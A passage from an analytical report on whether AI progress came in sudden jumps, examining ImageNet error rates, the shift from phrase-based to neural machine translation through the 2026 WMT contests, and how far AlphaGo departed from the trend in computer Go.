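| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 123 | 12 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% | 157 | 18 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 17% | 172 | 19 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 115 | 21 |

The error rate fell by far the most percentage points in 2012. Proportionally, that fall was typical of the faster period it belonged to, and those of 2014 and 2015 were larger. The lasting increase in the rate of improvement mattered more than the 2012 drop itself. Results were four years ahead of the old trend in 2012 and 21 years ahead in 2017. Even if the old rate had really been twice as fast, the lead would have grown from one and a half years to nearly eight.

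The winning error rate fell by about 33 per cent a year from 2011 to 2013. A forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted 2.4 per cent for 2017, close to the actual 2.25, but 5.3 per cent for 2015, when the winner had already reached 3.6. Progress was therefore uneven, even though the endpoint was predictable. The contest ended in 2017, and five years is a short period for judging whether a trend is smooth.

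Part of the new slope reflects a rapid increase in the number of teams and the depth of their networks. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, compared with 21 in the first three years combined. AlexNet had eight layers, a leading entry in 2014 had 19, and the network behind the 2015 result had 152.

Results on object detection give some idea of how much of the progress came from data. In this task, a program must find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. The best score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100 between 2013 and 2014, while the organisers enlarged the training set. Russakovsky and colleagues ran the same programs with the old and new training sets and found that the extra pictures added only three or four points. Training on the classification pictures as well added another one to three points, so most of the rise must have come from better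 methods.

### The 5.1 per cent human

Early in 2015, "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94 per cent and described it as the first to surpass human performance on the test. The human figure of 5.1 per cent came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people learn the categories and then label test pictures, at about one a minute. The first practised on 500 pictures and got 5.1 per cent of 1,500 wrong. The second practised on 100 and got 12.0 per cent of 258 wrong. With a sample of 1,500, the margin of error on the first person's result is about 1.1 points, so the difference of 0.16 points is too small to show that the network did better.

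An error rate of 5 per cent on this test represents different abilities in a person and a network, because they make different kinds of mistake. The first person made about 76 mistakes, of which 28 involved fine distinctions, such as those among more than 120 kinds of dog. In another 18 cases, the person did not notice that the correct category was on the list. Without these two kinds of mistake, the person's error rate would have been about 2 per cent, lower than that of any winning network. GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014, had trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and with pictures altered by photo filters.

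Untrained people did much worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people got between 11 and 26 per cent wrong, with a median of 19 per cent. By these figures, programs took more than 14 years from LeCun's 1998 network to reach the level of an untrained person, and then only three to pass a trained one. Both benchmarks are rough, since one rests on five acquaintances of the researchers and the other on a single annotator. But reducing the error from 19 to 5 per cent takes less than two halvings, so at the rate of progress in those years, programs would have crossed any similar range quickly.

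In September 2014, the best network still made more errors than the first annotator. Russakovsky and colleagues predicted then that people would soon need considerable effort, expertise and time to beat the best programs, and this came true within months.

The test's labels also limited how far error rates could fall. Of the 1,500 pictures that the first annotator labelled, five had the wrong official label, so a program that was always right would still have an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. This is too little to explain the slower progress after 2015. Subtracting 0.3 points from each year's error rate changes the falls in 2016 and 2017 only from 17 and 25 per cent to 18 and 28. Ambiguous pictures may matter more. GoogLeNet made 24 of its mistakes (1.6 per cent of the sample) on pictures that contained several objects and gave little indication of which one had been labelled. As error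 rates approached 2 per cent, a growing share of the remaining errors probably came from having to guess which object the labeller meant.

### Better algorithms or more computing power

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to estimate how much of the progress since AlexNet came from better algorithms, more computing power and more data. They fitted a formula to the published results of over a hundred networks. It uses the computing power used in training, the number of training pictures and the year to predict how often a network's first guess is correct. The year stands in for the quality of the algorithms.

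Dividing the credit is difficult because the three reinforce one another. Suppose better algorithms alone would add five points of accuracy, more computing power alone would also add five, and both together would add 16. Whichever comes second then seems to contribute 11 points. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order. This average, known as the Shapley value, is eight points for each factor in the example.

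| Comparison | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network from 2015 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger network from 2022 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Algorithms thus contributed most in the early years, when error rates in the contest were falling fastest, and computing power contributed more later. By this estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier measured this directly by retraining 15 published networks. The best of them matched AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the computing power, a halving every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target and that measured progress is faster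 with harder targets. In their model, the halving time varies about tenfold depending on the target.

The nine-month figure doesn't show whether algorithms improved smoothly. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few early results to estimate a changing one, and they warn against reading the assumption as a finding. Their comparisons also start with AlexNet, so they don't show how much of the 2012 jump came from better algorithms.

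A 2022 experiment by Andrej Karpathy gives a hint about that jump. He took a digit-reading network that LeCun had published in 1989 and added later techniques, including dropout and rectified units. With the same data and no extra computing power, its error rate fell by more than half. But when Karpathy replaced it with a miniature version of a modern design, the transformer, using the same amount of computation, it performed badly. As with chess engines, some of the better methods work well only on bigger computers, and there is no single right way to divide the gains from those methods between algorithms and computing power.

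## Machine translation: from phrase tables to neural networks

Neural networks became the dominant method in machine translation between 2014 and 2016, a few years after their first large gains in speech recognition and image classification. By then, researchers had been forecasting good automatic translation for sixty years. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. The Georgetown team had chosen the sentences. Extrapolating from this one demonstration, its leader, Léon Dostert, said that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

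In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in the field, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. His example was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a machine all the knowledge of this kind it would need.

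In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to look into machine translation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. According to Hutchins (1996), some of the report's twenty appendices had as much impact as its 34-page main text, especially John Carroll's comparison of human and machine translations. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, quotes the committee's verdict that no machine had yet translated general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Nelson could name only a few American projects still running, including those at Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA.

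The committee predicted the near future correctly, but its report also contributed to that outcome. American funding collapsed afterwards, so the slow progress of the following decade doesn't show what steady funding would have achieved.

### Phrase tables

Around 1990, IBM researchers who had worked on speech recognition applied the same idea to translation. To translate a German sentence G, their method looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of P(G | E) × P(E). A language model again supplies P(E). From about 2003, the leading programs used a phrase table to estimate P(G | E), which measures how well the two sentences match. Software built this table by aligning the words in millions of translated sentence pairs and listing every short run of words with its translations and their frequencies.

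The German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" means "I have read the book". The table might list "I have" for "Ich habe", "the book" for "das Buch" and "read" for "gelesen". In the German order, these give "I have the book read". The program also tries other orders, with a penalty for each jump, and the language model scores "I have read the book" enough higher to outweigh the penalty. But in a longer German sentence the verb may come twenty words later, and these programs usually didn't allow jumps of more than about six words. The table also stored "Buch" and its plural "Bücher" as unrelated entries.

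Phrase-based translation improved with more training text, but each additional word helped less. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained a phrase-based program to translate from English to Spanish. It scored 16.4 BLEU points out of 100 with about 377,000 words of translated text, and 28.4 with 386 million words. This is an average gain of 1.2 points per doubling of the text. At that rate, two more points would have required over a billion words.

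Ralph Grishman, a specialist in language processing, was the colleague of Ernest Davis who said that two BLEU points were very hard to win. In the email that Grace quotes, Davis writes that in such fields a nearly trivial method typically does fairly well, moderate work improves on it, and after that researchers need enormous collections of data and a great deal of tuning for steadily smaller gains. Most of the groups that entered NIST's translation tests in both 2008 and 2009 did better the second time, but progress was slow. A chart that Rico Sennrich presented in 2016 compares the University of Edinburgh's English-to-German programs on the same set of 2013 news articles. The phrase-based ones improved from 20.3 points in 2013 to 21.5 in 2016, and at that rate a gain of two points would take five years.

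### How a neural network translates a sentence

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google published *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which replaced the phrase table and the language model with a single trained system made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" one word at a time, and after each word it updates a list of numbers that represents the sentence so far. The decoder starts from the final list and calculates a probability for every word in its English vocabulary. It picks "I", takes that word as its next input, picks "have", and continues until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence.

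The weakness of this design is that one list of fixed length has to represent any sentence, however long. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed it the same year with a technique called attention, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a separate list hⱼ for each German word. Before choosing an English word, the decoder gives every German word a relevance score eⱼ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

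wⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The decoder then chooses the next word using the weighted average of the lists, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

Most of the weight falls on "Ich" when the decoder produces "I", and on "habe" when it produces "have". Suppose that for the third English word, "Ich", "habe", "das", "Buch" and "gelesen" score 0, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.7, 1, 2.7 and 54.6, so "gelesen" gets 88 per cent of the weight, and the decoder picks "read". The weight then moves back to "das" and "Buch" for "the book". There is no penalty for taking the verb from the end of the sentence. The network learns to set the scores while training on whole translated sentences, so nobody has to mark which words correspond.

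### From 2014 to Google's switch

The first results were mixed. On the English-to-French test of WMT, a yearly translation contest, a standard phrase-based program scored 33.3 in 2014 and the best entry scored 37.0. Five of Sutskever's networks together scored 34.8. Attention raised the score of Bahdanau's network from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training brought it to 28.5, still well below the phrase-based program. But the network had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.2, slightly ahead of the phrase-based program's 35.6. Researchers could see from this comparison that much of the remaining problem was vocabulary, which they had a good chance of fixing.

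They fixed it within two years, partly by splitting rare words into common pieces. Koehn's textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* (2017) recounts that only one purely neural system, from Montreal, entered WMT in 2015. It was competitive and had the highest BLEU score for English to German, but it lost to the statistical systems overall. In 2016 neural systems won for almost all language pairs, and by 2017 nearly every entry was neural.

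Human judges saw the improvement too. In the 2016 contest, they ranked Edinburgh's neural systems first or joint first among systems limited to the official training data in seven of the eight translation directions Edinburgh entered. In *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (2016), Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues studied translators' corrections to machine translations of TED talks from English into German. The neural output needed 26 per cent less editing than the best phrase-based system's and had about half as many word-order errors, which had been a particular weakness of phrase tables.

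Google switched Chinese-to-English translation to a neural network in September 2016 and several more language pairs in November. Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues had bilingual raters score translations from 0 to 6 for *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The last column shows how much of the gap in scores between the old system and human translators the new system closed.

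| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 88% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 59% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The raters saw single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which flatters a system that translates one sentence at a time.

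Google announced that its service had improved more in one leap than in the previous ten years combined. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), an independent account by Gideon Lewis-Kraus in the *New York Times Magazine*, gives this some support. It reports that an early neural version beat the old system by seven BLEU points from English to French. Macduff Hughes, who ran Google Translate, said that his team had not gained even half as much in four years. The old system had therefore improved by less than 0.9 points a year, and the switch was worth at least eight years of progress at that rate. Users of Google Translate saw a jump close to the ten-year threshold and perhaps above it, while researchers saw more gradual progress, because Google had adopted more than two years of published work at once.

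Google also used more computation. Training one of its models took 96 graphics processors about six days, whereas Sutskever's team had used eight for ten days, so processor-days rose about sevenfold in two years.

### A change of slope, seen in one language pair

English-to-German translation has the most useful record because researchers reported results on WMT's 2014 test for years. The earlier trend comes from Sennrich's chart, where Edinburgh's best statistical system scored 20.3 in 2013, 20.9 in 2014 and 22.0 in 2015, an average gain of 0.85 points a year. The table applies that rate to the 2014 test.

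| Year | System | BLEU | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best statistical system | 20.7 | – |
| 2015 | Stanford's networks with attention | 23.0 | 2 |
| 2016 | Google's networks | 26.3 | 5 |
| 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 | 6 |
| 2018 | Transformer with improved training | 29.3 | 6 |
| 2018 | Transformer with 226 million extra German sentences | 35.0 | 13 |

On the official training data, the largest gain in any year was 3.3 points, in 2016. At the old rate, that much progress would have taken about four years, so the discontinuity was three years. Measured against the phrase-based systems' slower rate of 0.4 points a year, it would still be only seven years. No single result was ten years early, but the curve became steeper, with scores rising by 2.6 points a year from 2014 to 2017, three times the old rate.

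The last row is harder to classify. Sergey Edunov and colleagues obtained it in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) by using a program to translate German text into English and training on the resulting sentence pairs. The gain of 6.6 points over 2017 is a discontinuity of seven years at the old rate of 0.85 points a year, and of more than ten years at a rate of 0.4. Against the new trend since 2014, it is a discontinuity of less than two years. The gain also reflects a large increase in data.

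More computing power can't fully explain the new rate of progress. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer, which dropped the word-by-word encoder and relied on attention throughout. It beat Google's combined networks by two points with, by their estimate, about an eighth of the training computation.

These scores come from different teams, which prepared the text for BLEU in slightly different ways. Those differences can shift a score by a point or more, as much as a year's progress under the old trend.

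### What BLEU recorded and what it missed

Google's researchers also trained their English-to-French system to increase BLEU directly. The score rose from 40.4 to 41.2, about a year's worth of progress at the old rate, but the average human rating fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44.

The back-translation result shows the opposite error, in which BLEU missed an improvement. Half of the English sentences in the 2014 test had been translated from German. Back-translation raises BLEU mainly on such sentences, so critics suspected that it did little for text originally written in English. In *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back-Translation* (2020), Edunov and colleagues found that professional translators preferred the output of systems trained with back-translation for both kinds of text, because it was more fluent. BLEU missed this for text originally written in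 English because the reference translations were in less natural German.

When neural systems overtook phrase-based ones also depended on how much translated text a language had. In Koehn and Knowles's English-to-Spanish experiment, a neural system trained on 377,000 words scored 1.6, against 16.4 for the phrase-based one. The neural system led by a point with 24 million words, and by 31.1 to 28.4 with 386 million. A forecaster following a language with few translations would have seen no reason to switch to neural systems in 2016. Poor tuning accounted for part of the neural system's weakness with little data. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed in 2019 that a carefully tuned neural system could overtake phrase-based ones with far less data than this experiment suggested.

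### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, a year and a half after its parity claim for speech, Microsoft announced human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Hany Hassan and colleagues, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual raters gave Microsoft's best system about 69 points out of 100, and a new professional translation about the same. The contest's original human translation scored 62, so the result depended heavily on which human translation served as the standard.

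Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison, using professional translators as raters. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) reports how often the raters preferred each version.

| Question and material | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
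| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, the machine's lead was too small to be significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version. A program that translates each sentence separately may give a company two different names in one article, an error that can't be seen in either sentence alone. The same year, Antonio Toral and colleagues objected that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which made them simpler to translate back. The human translations were clearly better on text originally written in Chinese. Microsoft had shown that its own raters judged its system equal to professionals on isolated news sentences, a much narrower result than its paper's title suggests.

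Forecasts made just before Google's switch to neural translation have proved fairly accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median forecast for when machines would translate as well as an untrained bilingual person was 2024.

Translation companies measure machine translation by the time a professional needs to correct its output. Translated, an Italian company, reported in 2022 that this time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds, while correcting a colleague's translation takes about 1 second. Extending the fall in a straight line gives 1 second in 2027, but assuming a constant percentage fall gives about 2031. The time fell fairly steadily through the switch to neural networks, but this is weak evidence about machine translation in general. Translated sells both the translations and the software,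 chooses the translators and the texts, and can also speed up editing by improving its editing program.

### General language models, 2025 and 2026

Most of the best systems are now general-purpose language models, trained on text of every kind. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared 60 systems, using professional annotators for half of the language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and finished in the top group for 14 pairs. The human reference translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15. Konstantin Dranch, a co-author of the findings who works for a translation technology company, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025) that dedicated services such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task.

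The machines did this well even though the organisers had used software to pick the news, speech and social-media texts most likely to cause errors. The organisers also gave the raters whole documents, which answers the main objection to the 2018 claim. But there was only one commissioned human translation for each language pair, so the results don't mean that machines would beat the best translators.

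People did better in the 2026 contest. *In the Blind* (2026), by Diptesh Kanojia and colleagues, who entered the contest, reanalyses the official ratings that 383 annotators gave to 48 systems. Translations written from scratch by people came first. Machine translations corrected by people came second when each document counted equally, but eighth, behind six participating systems, when each passage counted equally. The analysis had human translations for only six of its sixteen language pairs, and the test differed from the previous year's, so the two results don't show that machines got worse.

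Much of the remaining human advantage is in translating speech. The contestants assembled their own entry mostly from the output of language models and translation programs. It trailed human translation from scratch by 14.3 points out of 100 on spoken material and by 3.6 on the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on texts with video or screenshots, scoring 74.7 on them and 88.6 on plain text.

Annotators are expensive and disagree with each other, so researchers also use language models as judges. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, reports how closely several automatic measures matched the 2026 human ratings. For whole systems, agreement was 0.885 out of 1 for a BLEU variant and 0.924 for the best language model. For individual passages, the figures were 0.57 and 0.74. BLEU can still rank systems tolerably well, but it is poor at picking the better of two good translations.

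Some newer measures are no better at this. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested programs trained to predict human ratings on English-to-Chinese translations from the 2025 contest. The program whose rankings agreed best with the raters' picked the best of eight translations 14 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random choice. In the 2025 contest, an entry that led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human raters.

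Language models used as judges can favor different translations than human raters do. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the contest's entries. The model put corrected machine output at the top, with an average rank of 1.3, and translation from scratch in the middle, at 13.3. Human raters had ranked translation from scratch first.

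This matters for the newest models, whose scores so far come mostly from such judges. In Tencent's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.2 out of 100 for translation between English and 31 widely tested languages, and 93.8 for 64 languages with less text. Microsoft's dedicated translation service scored 89.1 and 79.4 on the same two groups. On this test, the best general models therefore do almost as well on languages with little text, where the switch to neural translation had been delayed, as on the others. But the sentences have been public since 2022, so models may have trained on them. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also received the highest overall score. A different judge ranked it fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

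Older tests can no longer separate the leading systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes a widely used 2024 test of 55 languages and dialects as mostly "solved" and much easier than the 2026 contest. However, some languages still have too little text for the usual methods. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes an entry for Northern Sami, a language of northern Scandinavia. Its developer built the system from dictionaries and translation rules, as the Georgetown team had done in 1954.

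## AlphaGo, 2014 to 2017: how far it departed from the trend

Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and Google's first translation networks, was among the first to train a strong neural network for Go, in 2014. Fifteen months later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Go programs had improved little against professionals in the previous four years, so many people saw the result as a sudden break. But AlphaGo had far more hardware and staff than earlier programs, and estimates of how far it departed from the trend depend on how one adjusts for those resources.

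### What was public beforehand

In December 2014 two teams trained convolutional networks, the type used in AlexNet, to predict the next move in games between strong players. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, reported that they could predict 41.1 per cent of moves correctly in one collection of games and 44.4 per cent in another. Their program played the predicted moves without any search. It consistently beat GNU Go, an open-source program that didn't use Monte Carlo tree search, and won some games against Fuego.

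Ten days later, Sutskever and three colleagues, two of them from DeepMind, reported a network that predicted 55 per cent of expert moves. According to their paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), a human 6 dan does about equally well. Without searching ahead, the network beat GNU Go in 97 per cent of games and matched a tree-search program that simulated two million positions a move. But it won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which held 2 dan on the KGS server.

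The obvious next step was to add search. Brundage describes darkforest, a program developed by one or two people at Facebook. By early 2016 its best version held a solid 5 dan on KGS, two to three grades higher than a few months earlier. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan there, reportedly because it now used neural networks. Most voters in the 2012 forum poll had expected a 7 dan program by early 2014.

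*Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that from 2012 to 2015 the best program could beat a top professional with four handicap stones but lost with three, except in one exhibition game that Zen won in 2013. In October 2015 Zen lost 3–1 to the amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut, according to *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016). That month, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. News came out in November that Google and Facebook were both working on Go, but DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016.

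### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and used neural networks for its two hardest parts, choosing which moves to examine and judging who is ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained these networks.

The policy network has 13 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games by 6 to 9 dan players on KGS, which took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. It correctly predicted 57 per cent of expert moves.

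A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. The software made the copy's moves in games it won slightly more likely in future, and its moves in games it lost slightly less likely. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the copy beat the original more than 80 per cent of the time. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi.

The value network takes a position and predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the self-trained policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After training on these positions, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training data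 and 0.234 on new data. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out by the policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation. Go programmers had lacked a fast and accurate evaluation since the 1960s.

During a game, AlphaGo searches by repeatedly choosing the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + 5 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far of playouts through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, and N(a) and N count playouts as in the older UCT formula. Under UCT, an untried move has an unlimited bonus, so the program has to try all 200 or so moves. Suppose AlphaGo has run 100 playouts, 60 of them through a move with a probability of 40 per cent. That move's bonus is now 0.33. An untried move with a probability of 1 per cent has a bonus of 0.5,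 so AlphaGo will soon try it. An untried move with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a bonus of only 0.05, so AlphaGo won't try it unless the better-looking moves turn out badly.

When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. A much simpler program chooses the playout moves. It correctly predicts only 24 per cent of expert moves but is 1,500 times faster than the policy network. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has examined most often.

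DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and entering the resulting versions in a tournament. All the AlphaGo versions below ran on one machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo without playouts | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2,077 |
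| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |

Without the value network, AlphaGo was a policy network combined with tree search, and both ideas were public by the end of 2014. That version was 487 points above Crazy Stone, and the value network added another 474. About half of the lead therefore came from implementing known ideas well on good hardware. The table contradicts Brundage's remark that AlphaGo outplayed every existing program even without tree search. AlphaGo did outplay them without playouts, but its policy network alone, with no search, was weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen.

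### Results against programs and people

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone and 86 per cent against Zen. A version running on many machines won every game against other programs and 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine version.

This larger version played Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan. It won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal games. DeepMind anchored its rating scale to Fan's published rating of 2,908, so the comparison between programs and people on that scale depends heavily on these ten games. Winning eight games out of ten corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and AlphaGo's rating was 3,140.

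After the games, it was still unclear how AlphaGo would do against stronger players. Diamond quotes the Korean professional Hajin Lee, who thought AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan but doubted it could face the world's best. The referee, Toby Manning, noted serious mistakes by Fan in several games and one "particularly crass" move by AlphaGo.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. DeepMind had enlarged both networks since October and retrained the value network several times on games AlphaGo played against itself. According to Lee and colleagues, a rating list kept by Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, then put AlphaGo second in the world at 3,590, between Ke Jie at 3,624 and Lee Sedol at 3,525.

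### Hardware, staff and the scaling tests

DeepMind also ran AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds a move and the same networks throughout.

| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

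Hardware alone thus moved AlphaGo from strong amateur to professional level. More than half the gain came from adding a second graphics processor, probably because a single one could not evaluate positions as fast as the search produced them. Going from 8 to 280 graphics processors added only 278 points, or 180 for each tenfold increase.

The version with 176 graphics processors played Fan Hui. The largest version appears only in these tests. Thompson and colleagues include its processors in their estimate of the hardware used against Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo played that match on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

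In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors and Zen on eight, and neither used graphics processors. Brundage found no other Go program of the time that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. But MoGo had used 800 cores in 2008, so large clusters were not new to Go. AlphaGo's graphics processors were more unusual, but the largest version of darkforest used 64 of them, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo.

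With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, a difference Brundage calls slight. On DeepMind's scale, 230 points is about one amateur grade, so this version led by a little over one grade. The version that played Fan Hui led Crazy Stone by more than five grades.

The teams also differed in size. Brundage puts DeepMind's at 15 to 20 people, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who both had long experience of computer Go. Lee and colleagues estimated that, to repeat the work, a group with four graphics processors would need about a year to train the networks and 80 months to generate the self-play games. The 80 months is probably far too long, because that figure assumes 100 games for each of the 30 million training positions. Silver and colleagues describe one game per position, which would take about 24 days. A small group could then have finished in 13 months,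 but only if every design choice and setting had been right the first time.

### A decade early, or a few years?

On the day of DeepMind's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about advanced AI, wrote on Facebook that the result was "at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". He took it as a sign that neural networks were beginning to capture something basic about human intelligence, and as evidence that a new algorithm can produce a sudden gain in ability.

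He attributed the figure of a decade to AlphaGo's developers. But they had written that people previously thought such a win was at least a decade away. That describes what people expected, and the trend could have pointed to an earlier date.

Expectations also varied. Brundage cites a 2014 article in *Wired* in which Coulom guessed that a program would need about ten more years to beat the best players. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, and Bowling said it would take five years at most. At about the same time, specialists at a gathering on game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Bowling and the specialists were right. Coulom's date was eight years too late, and Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation was only a year off. Brundage knew of no systematic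 survey, so nobody can say what the typical expert expected.

Brundage argued that a fair trend should account for hardware, data and effort. On this view, AlphaGo was the state of the art for large budgets and Crazy Stone was the state of the art for small ones. AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the published record, but it was not obvious whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for those factors.

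The handicap record gives the simplest check on how early AlphaGo was. Programs had historically gained slightly less than a stone a year. In March 2012, Zen won with a four-stone handicap, which Nick Wedd, on computer-go.info, counts as worth three and a half stones. At the historical rate, programs would have reached parity with top professionals around the end of 2015 or in 2016. AlphaGo reached it then, in line with the old trend. But progress had been slow for three years, so compared with what the best programs could do in 2015, AlphaGo was about three and a half years early, which is still far short of a decade.

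The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone on DeepMind's scale, which puts 230 points between amateur grades. The gap is therefore 5.3 grades, or about five years of progress at one grade a year. Dividing the gap by Thompson and colleagues' average of 84 points a year gives 14 years, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But that average is based on European ratings, which usually put only 100 points between amateur grades, so it can't be applied directly to a gap on DeepMind's scale.

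Even five grades may be too many, because games between similar programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength. On Wedd's scale, a professional 2 dan like Fan equals an amateur 6⅔ dan. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan, which suggests that it was about one grade stronger than him and therefore less than two grades above the 6 dan that Crazy Stone and Zen held on KGS.

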